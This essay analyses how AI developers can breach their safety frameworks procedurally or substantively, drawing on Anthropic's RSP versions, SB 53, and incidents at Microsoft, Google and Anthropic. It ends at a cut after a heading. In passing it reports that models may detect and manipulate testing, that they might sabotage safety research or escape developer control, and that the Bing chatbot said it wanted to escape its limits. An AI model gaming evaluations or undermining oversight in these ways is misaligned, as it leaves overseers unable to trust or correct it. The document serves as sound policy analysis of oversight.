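# Procedural and substantive breaches of AI developers' safety frameworks

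## What safety frameworks require and two ways to breach them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test whether its models pose severe risks, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and what protections it will put in place if they do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

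The frameworks started as voluntary promises, but California law now requires the largest developers to keep some of them. A developer can breach its framework in two ways. It can fail to follow a procedure, for example by finishing a test late or never publishing a report, or it can run or release a model that is more dangerous than the framework allows. Procedural failures are usually easy to prove and may do no harm. The frameworks exist to prevent the second kind of breach, but outsiders can seldom prove that one has happened.

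### From test to published report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, shows the usual sequence most plainly. It pairs each capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability) with required safeguards (the protections that must be in place once a model reaches that level). For instance, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model at that level needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and would let a thief run it elsewhere.

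Anthropic's staff first check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model qualifies if its results on relevant tests match those expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. If neither condition is met, the model needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, asks for it. Otherwise, it goes through a comprehensive assessment. Staff map the most likely routes to catastrophe, test for the skills each route needs, and try hard to draw those skills out. They use versions of the model without safety training, because an attacker might find a way around that training. Ideally, all this takes about a month.

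The developer then makes a determination, its own recorded judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, staff write up the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Staff have to show that the model is safely below the threshold. If they cannot, Anthropic undertakes to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards.

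If they decide that a model needs stronger protections, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which argues that the protections are good enough. The report must include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and a way to quickly fix jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The same two officers decide whether to approve it. If the full protections are not ready, they can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If that is not possible either, Anthropic said it would withdraw the model from use or, if the gap was in security, delete its weights.

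Before a release, the two officers share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The company publishes summaries of the reports when it deploys the model. Readers mostly find this material in a system card, the report on a model's capabilities and safety tests that a developer usually publishes at release.

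OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, follows much the same order with different labels. It sorts models into three tiers for each of several risks. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model substantially increases what small organisations can do, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to accept the remaining risk, and the company describes the final decision as a holistic judgement. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. This describes past practice, so it is weaker than the rule Anthropic stated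 in Version 2.2.

### Steps and limits

Safety frameworks can include promises about the steps a developer will take and promises about how much danger it will accept. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a promise of the first kind: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Anyone can check this by looking at the publication dates. OpenAI makes a promise of the second kind about models whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels: "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". Checking this requires knowing how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work.

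A developer commits a procedural breach when it fails to take a required step, takes it late, or takes it without making the required record, whatever the model's actual risk. It commits a substantive breach when it runs or releases a model that exceeds a threshold without the safeguards required at that threshold. Either can happen without the other. In the table below, a model is within its limits if it is below every threshold, or if it has crossed one and the matching safeguards are in place and work.

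| | Model within its limits | Model beyond its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Every step followed | The developer complies in full | The model is too dangerous even though the developer took every step it had promised |
| A step missed | Procedural breach only | Procedural breach and, where the model has passed a written threshold, substantive breach as well |

Most of the lapses that developers admit to fall in the bottom left cell. For example, Anthropic (2026) records in the public history of its policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late and judged the risk minimal.

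A developer can end up in the top right cell because its tests missed something. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. Anthropic warns that its systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Safeguards can also pass every test and then fail against a jailbreak that no tester thought of.

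A case can also fall into that cell without any breach, if the developer never wrote a threshold for the danger in question. Anthropic's Version 2.2 set no threshold and required no safeguards for the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and promised only ongoing assessment. A model with that ability could have done great damage without putting the company in breach of any limit, and the fault would have been in what the framework covered.

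Even where a threshold exists, it is not always clear what triggers it. One passage of Version 2.2 permits deployment if the model's capabilities "are sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", which is a condition on the model itself. Other passages depend on what Anthropic determines about the model. Under the first reading, an honest mistake in testing leads to a substantive breach. Under the second, the same mistake is not a breach, and a developer could violate the condition only by ignoring its own finding. Judging by the model's actual abilities seems better suited to the frameworks' purpose, because an honest report does not make a dangerous model safer. But a careful developer could then be in breach without knowing it.

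### Where the line blurs

If a developer releases a model without running its bioweapons tests, it has missed a step, so the case belongs in the bottom row. But nobody, including the developer, can say which column it belongs in. A late test would eventually provide some evidence about whether the model was within its limits all along. When the test is skipped, the only evidence is the absence of visible harm, which is weak evidence because few people would try to use the capability.

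Whether skipping a test is only a procedural breach can depend on what the framework requires when a developer does not know if its model is above the threshold. Under the rule in Version 2.2, a developer must treat its model as above the threshold unless it has shown otherwise. A developer that skipped the test and released the model with ordinary protections would therefore breach both the testing and safeguards requirements, even if the model later proved harmless. In a framework without such a rule, skipping the test remains a procedural breach until someone runs the test.

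Releasing a model without required safeguards can be described as both a procedural and a substantive breach. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard calls for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get catastrophic help from the model. A developer that leaves out the red-teaming has skipped a step and released a model that does not meet the standard. The developer will prefer to call this a paperwork problem, while its critics will prefer to call it a dangerous release. Either description could fit the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI allegedly released without required safeguards.

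One rough way to sort such cases is by what would repair them. A breach is procedural if writing the missing document would be enough, and substantive if the developer would have to withdraw the model or add protections. This does not settle every case, because a skipped test could be either kind of breach, and the only way to find out is to run the test.

Independent audits only partly clear this up. Since at least Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 2026, keeps that wording. There are decent reasons for the restriction, since an auditor can check dates and signatures from records, whereas reassessing a model's abilities means repeating much of the testing.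 But such a review can only place a developer in the top or bottom row of the table, and a developer can pass it even if its model is too dangerous.

### What SB 53 makes binding

Until 2026, nobody could fine a developer in California simply for departing from its own framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the effective date as January 1, 2026.

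The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training such a model and that, with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it gives expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

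The Legislature listed ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. It did not say where the thresholds should lie or how strong the safeguards should be. A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the developer must then comply with whatever it has written. A precise framework is therefore easier to breach than a vague one, which gives lawyers a reason to favour vagueness. Developers can also change their frameworks. For a material change, the Act requires only that they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

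A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It can do this in a system card. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

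The Act also forbids a large frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. The good-faith exception protects only statements, not conduct, and only if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer reasonably but wrongly announces that it ran every required test, it has a defence to the charge of misleading the public. It has no such defence for failing to run a test, though its good faith might persuade a court that the violation was less severe.

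Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty section applies when a developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The section does not distinguish between procedural and substantive breaches or explain how to rank severity or count violations. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue test. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

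Evidence of a breach may well have to come from inside the company. If an employee responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks reports a suspected violation to the Attorney General, the Act bars the developer from retaliating. The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

A breach of Anthropic's RSP or OpenAI's better-known Preparedness Framework is not automatically a breach of California law, because both companies address SB 53 in other documents. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Act. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents, and Williams and Freund note that it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties. However, the Act defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so an Attorney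 General could try to argue that the older documents also qualify. The Act's ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's management of catastrophic risk in general, so a false claim about following the RSP could be unlawful even if the lapse itself was not.

### How RSP 3.0 shifted the balance

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed which commitments Anthropic could breach. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

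Version 2.2 required Anthropic, at minimum, to protect the weights of any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress from theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 instead lists roughly that level of security among its recommendations for the industry. At a lower threshold, when a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Version 2.2 also required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to making this case.

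Some substantive promises remain. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It also says that if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay development for as long as it believes the lead lasts.

Most of the new version's additions are reports. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice consistent with that description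 or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The second option lets Anthropic weaken a described safeguard without breaching its policy, as long as it reports the change and keeps any protections it promised elsewhere. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that one company cannot keep the overall risk down, and that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second justification that bears more directly on breaches. Because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This is a serious point because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a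 threshold. A requirement is weaker than it looks if a developer can avoid it by interpreting its test results generously. A footnote to Version 2.2 of the old policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the update but came to view it more favourably, largely because the Risk Reports cover internal models and explain Anthropic's reasoning. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact and must obtain outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic later addressed some of these concerns. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and later that month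 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. Version 3.4 still separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry.

The same release can therefore breach Version 2.2 but not Version 3.0. If a model could dramatically speed up AI research and a foreign state could steal its weights, releasing it would have been a substantive breach of Version 2.2 unless Anthropic invoked the footnote. Under Version 3.0, unless Anthropic had a clear lead or its competitors all had strong safeguards, it could release the model and state in a Risk Report that the danger was high, without the release itself being a breach. Anthropic could still breach the policy through the report, for example by publishing it late or leaving out required analysis. It would also need an outside review if it significantly redacted the report, and approval from its board and the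 Long-Term Benefit Trust if its case for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

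## Anthropic's 2024 report of its own lapses

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with Version 2.0 and admitted that it had not fully complied with the old one. It had found the lapses in its first review of its own compliance. Anthropic's blog post *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a late set of evaluations, some changed tests and some evaluations that may have underestimated the models. A longer list in Anthropic's log of changes to the policy adds a fourth lapse, which concerned a safety buffer.

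Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the late evaluations but harder to check for the weakly run ones, because Anthropic relied on their results to decide that its models were safe to release.

### A missed date and a changed test

Version 1.0 of the policy required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, because a model can become more useful to an attacker without a new training run, for instance when someone writes better software for letting it operate a computer. Anthropic finished the last round before the disclosure three days after the three-month deadline.

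If a model had become dangerous in the meantime, the delay would have postponed discovering this and adding stronger protections by only three days, because Anthropic did eventually run the tests. Anthropic adds that its staff used the time to get better at drawing out the models' abilities, and that the policy defined the interval ambiguously. Even without those excuses, the lapse was nearly harmless.

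The second lapse was that Anthropic ran different autonomy tests from those in its policy without updating the policy first. These tests check for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive online without human help. In an appendix to Version 1.0, Anthropic had listed five tasks that it thought would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and infect some badly secured computers on a test network. In another, it had to retrain an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

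Anthropic says only that one could read the old policy as requiring an update. The text supports that reading fairly strongly. Anthropic had defined the autonomy threshold as a 50 per cent success rate on the tasks in the appendix, so changing the tasks changed the threshold. It had also given "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of an update, and the board had to approve updates after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This made it harder for staff to replace a test that a model might pass with one that it would fail. There is no sign that anyone did so, and Anthropic says the new tasks were a better measure of the same level of ability. But without an update, the board had no formal occasion to check that claim before the tests ran.

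### Tests that may have underrated the models

Version 1.0 required staff to use something close to the best elicitation techniques they knew of, because weaker ones might not draw out everything a model can do, and staff might then underestimate what a thief could do with stolen weights. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. It did not say which evaluations lacked them.

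Leaving out such techniques can greatly change a result. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten. Testers who allow only one attempt will usually record a failure. If they allow ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An attacker could also keep trying. With weak elicitation, Anthropic could therefore have missed that a model had already reached a warning level, and its determination would have been wrong even though every document was in order.

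Under Version 1.0, if it became apparent that a deployed model could reach the warning level after all, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Repeating the weak evaluations with the missing techniques was the direct way to check whether the model could reach that level, but Anthropic did not report doing so. It said that its internal Capability Report disclosed the limitations and that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

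The fourth lapse concerned the time between tests. Anthropic had meant its evaluations to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Since it tested after every fourfold increase, a model just below the warning level in one round would still need about 1.5 times as much compute to become dangerous by the next round. If the real margin was only threefold, the model could become dangerous before the next test.

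In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. They relied on past observations and rough predictions because, according to Anthropic, nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. With this kind of lapse, even a result that was correct on the day of the test may go out of date sooner than the testing schedule assumes. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

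### Was the risk minimal?

In the blog post, Anthropic gave three reasons for its verdict. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and the company's methodology "still showed we were sufficiently far from the thresholds". The first reason is a decent defense of the late evaluations, and the second is a decent defense of the changed tasks.

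The third argument is partly circular when applied to weak elicitation, because it relies on the results of the tests that are in doubt. It still has some force, because a few better prompts would not have been enough for a model that failed almost everything by a wide margin to reach the threshold, though they might have been for one that narrowly missed. The argument therefore depends on the size of the margin, and Anthropic gave no scores in either account of the lapses.

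Later events mostly support Anthropic. It first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released the more capable Claude Opus 4, and even then it described the step as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Its 2024 models were therefore probably well short of the threshold for weapons assistance, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic's own testing.

I would not rely on the same verdict for a newer model. The elicitation lapse was tolerable because the models were weak, but the same lapse with a model near a threshold could lead a developer to release it without required safeguards. Anthropic gave all four lapses the same label, while regulators in other industries grade violations by severity.

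### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking compliance. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mostly reflects the first conclusion.

| Lapse | Change to the rule | Change to the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations three days late | Six months between rounds instead of three | None announced |
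| Autonomy tasks changed without a policy update | No fixed list of tests | Anthropic intends to clarify ambiguities early |
| Missing elicitation techniques | Testers must match what realistic attackers could do | Staff systematically track the gaps |
| Sixfold buffer not established in one domain | No set buffer, only informal forecasts | None announced |

Only the elicitation lapse led to a clear fix in how staff work. In the other three cases, Anthropic changed the rule so that the same conduct would no longer break it.

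Anthropic did this because it found that three-month rounds pushed teams to test often rather than well, and that its most accurate tests changed too frequently for the board to approve each one in advance. It also thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. These are fair points, and a rule that nobody can follow is of little use. But a developer that cannot measure its safety margin could also respond by testing more often. Version 1.0 had raised the possibility of testing after every doubling of effective compute at higher risk levels. Anthropic instead kept the fourfold trigger and doubled the calendar interval.

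Version 2.0 was stricter in one important respect, because it counted a model as over a threshold unless staff showed otherwise. Version 2.2 kept this default. Under Version 1.0, nothing happened until a model triggered an evaluation, and Anthropic could then conclude that the evaluation had been too cautious and write a new one. The new default assigned the burden of proof better, though it left more to judgement.

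Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Anthropic also posted its announcement, argued about that trade. One objected that the need for stronger safeguards now depended on the personal judgement of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the new Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the two men could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The critic withdrew part of the complaint but still thought that an opaque internal process had replaced a measurable condition. The remaining criticism seems right for autonomy, where the old threshold was success on half of a set of tasks and the new policy had no comparable number.

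Version 2.0 also made the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for resolving unintentional ambiguities in the policy, so a dispute like the one over the placeholder tasks need not count as a lapse again. The officer must now promptly tell the board about noncompliance that poses material risk, while minimal cases can wait for a quarterly summary. The same version introduced the yearly outside review of procedural compliance.

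### How staff can report a breach

Employees may know about lapses that a company's review misses. In Version 1.0, Anthropic promised a reporting policy that would allow anonymous feedback, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. In Version 2.0, it committed to letting staff report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and to protecting them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's conduct can go to the board. This exception is useful because the officer approves releases and would otherwise judge complaints about his own decisions.

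Anthropic published the detailed policy in December 2025. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, points out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles violations of law and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published then. The reporting policy is written for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks research partners and organisations that evaluate the models can also use it. Anonymous reports go through a tool called NAVEX.

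Anthropic released a revised policy to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24. The revision adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about a possible violation before deciding whether to report it. This should help with cases like the placeholder tasks, where it was unclear whether anyone had broken a rule.

The revision also updates the reporting policy to match Version 3.0 of the RSP. Staff may have less to report as a result, because Version 3.0 turned some of the old requirements into recommendations for the industry.

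### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's 2024 list did not include a promise that later caused a public dispute. In Version 1.0, the company had committed to defining ASL-4, the next safety level, before it trained its first model that required ASL-3. The definition was to include the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give early warning of them, so that the next limits would be ready before a model could reach them.

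In October 2024 Anthropic did not yet have to fulfil the promise, because it had not placed any model at ASL-3. At least under the promise's original wording, that changed with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published in the newsletter Obsolete on the day of the release, reported that Anthropic had put the model under ASL-3 protections without publicly defining ASL-4.

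An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted that high-level thresholds existed but replied that Anthropic had originally also promised detailed warning-sign evaluations, which were still missing.

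Both sides are partly right. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a further danger with its CBRN-4 threshold, which a model reaches if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons. It could do this, for example, by lifting a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. But the threshold is not a set of warning-sign tests, and the glossary defines the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but has no entry for ASL-4.

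In its changelog for March 31, 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The shorter summary on its website mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced, so the charge that Anthropic made the change quietly is only partly right. Obsolete later corrected its article to note that a linked document did discuss the change.

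Anthropic had therefore dropped the promise almost two months before it released Claude Opus 4, so on this point the release did not breach the version then in force. Obsolete asked more broadly what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it before having to keep it. The spokesperson answered that changes need board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These steps make changes harder, but they do not stop Anthropic from removing a requirement shortly before it would have to meet it. A review that compares conduct only with the current rules would not record such a change as a lapse.

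### Later disclosures

In Version 2.0, Anthropic also promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible noncompliance. As of May 26, 2026, its public log of policy updates contained no second list of lapses. Staff may have found nothing worth listing, or the company may have chosen to leave out what they found, which a company reporting on itself has some incentive to do.

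The log also includes Anthropic's February 2026 determination that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In 2024, Anthropic had listed its reliance on rough predictions about the safety buffer as a lapse, because the policy then specified a number. By 2026 the policy required a judgement instead, so Anthropic could disclose a similar uncertainty without admitting to a breach.

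## Skipped reviews and late reports at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic found its 2024 lapses itself, but in three other cases outsiders accused a developer of missing a step it had promised to take. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India in late 2022, reportedly without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests. In early 2026, Anthropic gave outside companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, weeks before it published an analysis of the model's risks.

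Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had used GPT-4 in the test. People agree on when Google published its report but disagree about what it had promised. The Anthropic case is the hardest to judge, because the company's policy never defined "public deployment" and one of the deadlines depends on a date that only Anthropic knows.

### GPT-4 in Bing in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a review process for new models two years before Anthropic published the first safety framework. In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger review before a model's first release or later use in another product. Microsoft said several models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

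The test in India became public before anyone publicly connected it with the board. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape its limits and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that people in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier.

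The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had drawn attention to the earlier test. According to Futurism, testers were complaining of similar behaviour on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the launch. A Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm that the company had been testing the chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* explains that Microsoft limited conversations to five turns after the February launch because the chatbot strayed from its intended behaviour in long ones. The complaints from India might have prompted such a limit sooner. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the test at first, or what it might have learned from it.

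The lapse first looked like a failure to listen to testers. People close to OpenAI later claimed that Microsoft had also skipped a required review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes how OpenAI's board of directors came to distrust Altman, the company's chief executive. Among other things, he did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In winter 2022, he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

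In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in *The New Yorker*, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

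According to the summary, Microsoft also kept the test from OpenAI's leadership, which seems to conflict with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff or came before Microsoft's decision. Either way, Microsoft appears to have skipped the review, while OpenAI's failure was that its directors did not hear about it through any formal channel.

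Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the *New York Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. If the chatbot had run on an older model, the joint board might have had nothing new to review. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. As Madhyamam describes it, Microsoft confirmed which model it had used, but not that the approval was missing. The evidence for the missing approval is what insiders told reporters, though Hagey and *The New Yorker* both reported it.

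If the reports are right, this was a procedural breach of an agreement between two companies. There is no sign that the early GPT-4 posed a catastrophic risk, and the joint board might well have approved the test.

### A late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, its name for a system card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing and that Google was going back on its promises. In July 2023, Google and other companies had pledged at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Google's advertised claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" implied that the model qualified.

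Google published a model card 22 days after the release, on April 16. Its eight pages included only a brief section on safety tests. On April 28, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. The evaluations showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though Google judged that the model was not yet dangerous. Google also wrote that it had used external testers, but did not name them.

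The dispute returned in August, when 60 British parliamentarians, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. The activist group PauseAI organised the letter. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the parliamentarians relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google had thereby promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, had taken part in testing. The parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and objected that Google had not said whether the UK AI Security Institute was among its testers.

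Google offered two defences. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. After the letter, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But the Institute received the model only after the release.

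The first defence is weak because the public was already using the model. Calling a model "experimental" signals that it may change, but does not make it less available or capable. If the label justified a delay, a developer could call any release a trial and postpone the report it had tied to that release.

Google has a better argument in the text of the Seoul commitments, which call for a public report but set no date. Under a literal reading, Google met that requirement in April. But the same reading would excuse a report published a year late, when most users would have moved on to a newer model. The White House pledge fits the complaint better because it ties reports to releases, though it doesn't state the exact timing either. Google seems to have violated the evident purpose of both pledges, but it may not have broken the wording of the one the parliamentarians invoked. Neither pledge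 was part of Google's own safety framework, so the late report was not strictly a breach of that framework.

Release day may also be the wrong deadline to focus on. A developer's own staff often use a powerful model for weeks before customers do, and some of the worst risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research, arise during that time. Anthropic accounted for this when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, setting separate deadlines for public releases and internal use.

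### Two deadlines in Anthropic's policy

In Version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic also promised shorter updates, because a much stronger model could appear between regular Risk Reports. In each update, Anthropic would discuss how a new model's abilities and tendencies changed the analysis in its last Risk Report.

The public-deployment rule applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any in the last report. The update is due as soon as the model is released.

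The internal-use rule applies to some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. A model is in scope if the company determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", and the company then has 30 days to publish. A footnote limits these risks to the dangers in Anthropic's list of thresholds, namely chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system and automated research. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope.

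Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to test these rules. Its timeline in 2026 was as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Version 3.0 of the RSP takes effect. On the same day, Anthropic makes an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. |
| March | Many outside partners are probably using the model by now, although Anthropic has given no exact date. |
| March 26 | An update is due if Anthropic determined on the first day of internal use that the model was in scope. |
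| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its analysis of the risks. |

The analysis was in two documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the model's capabilities and each of the dangers in the policy. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines the danger of the model acting against the company's wishes, for example by tampering with safety research or the training data of future models.

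### Did the partners' access count as public?

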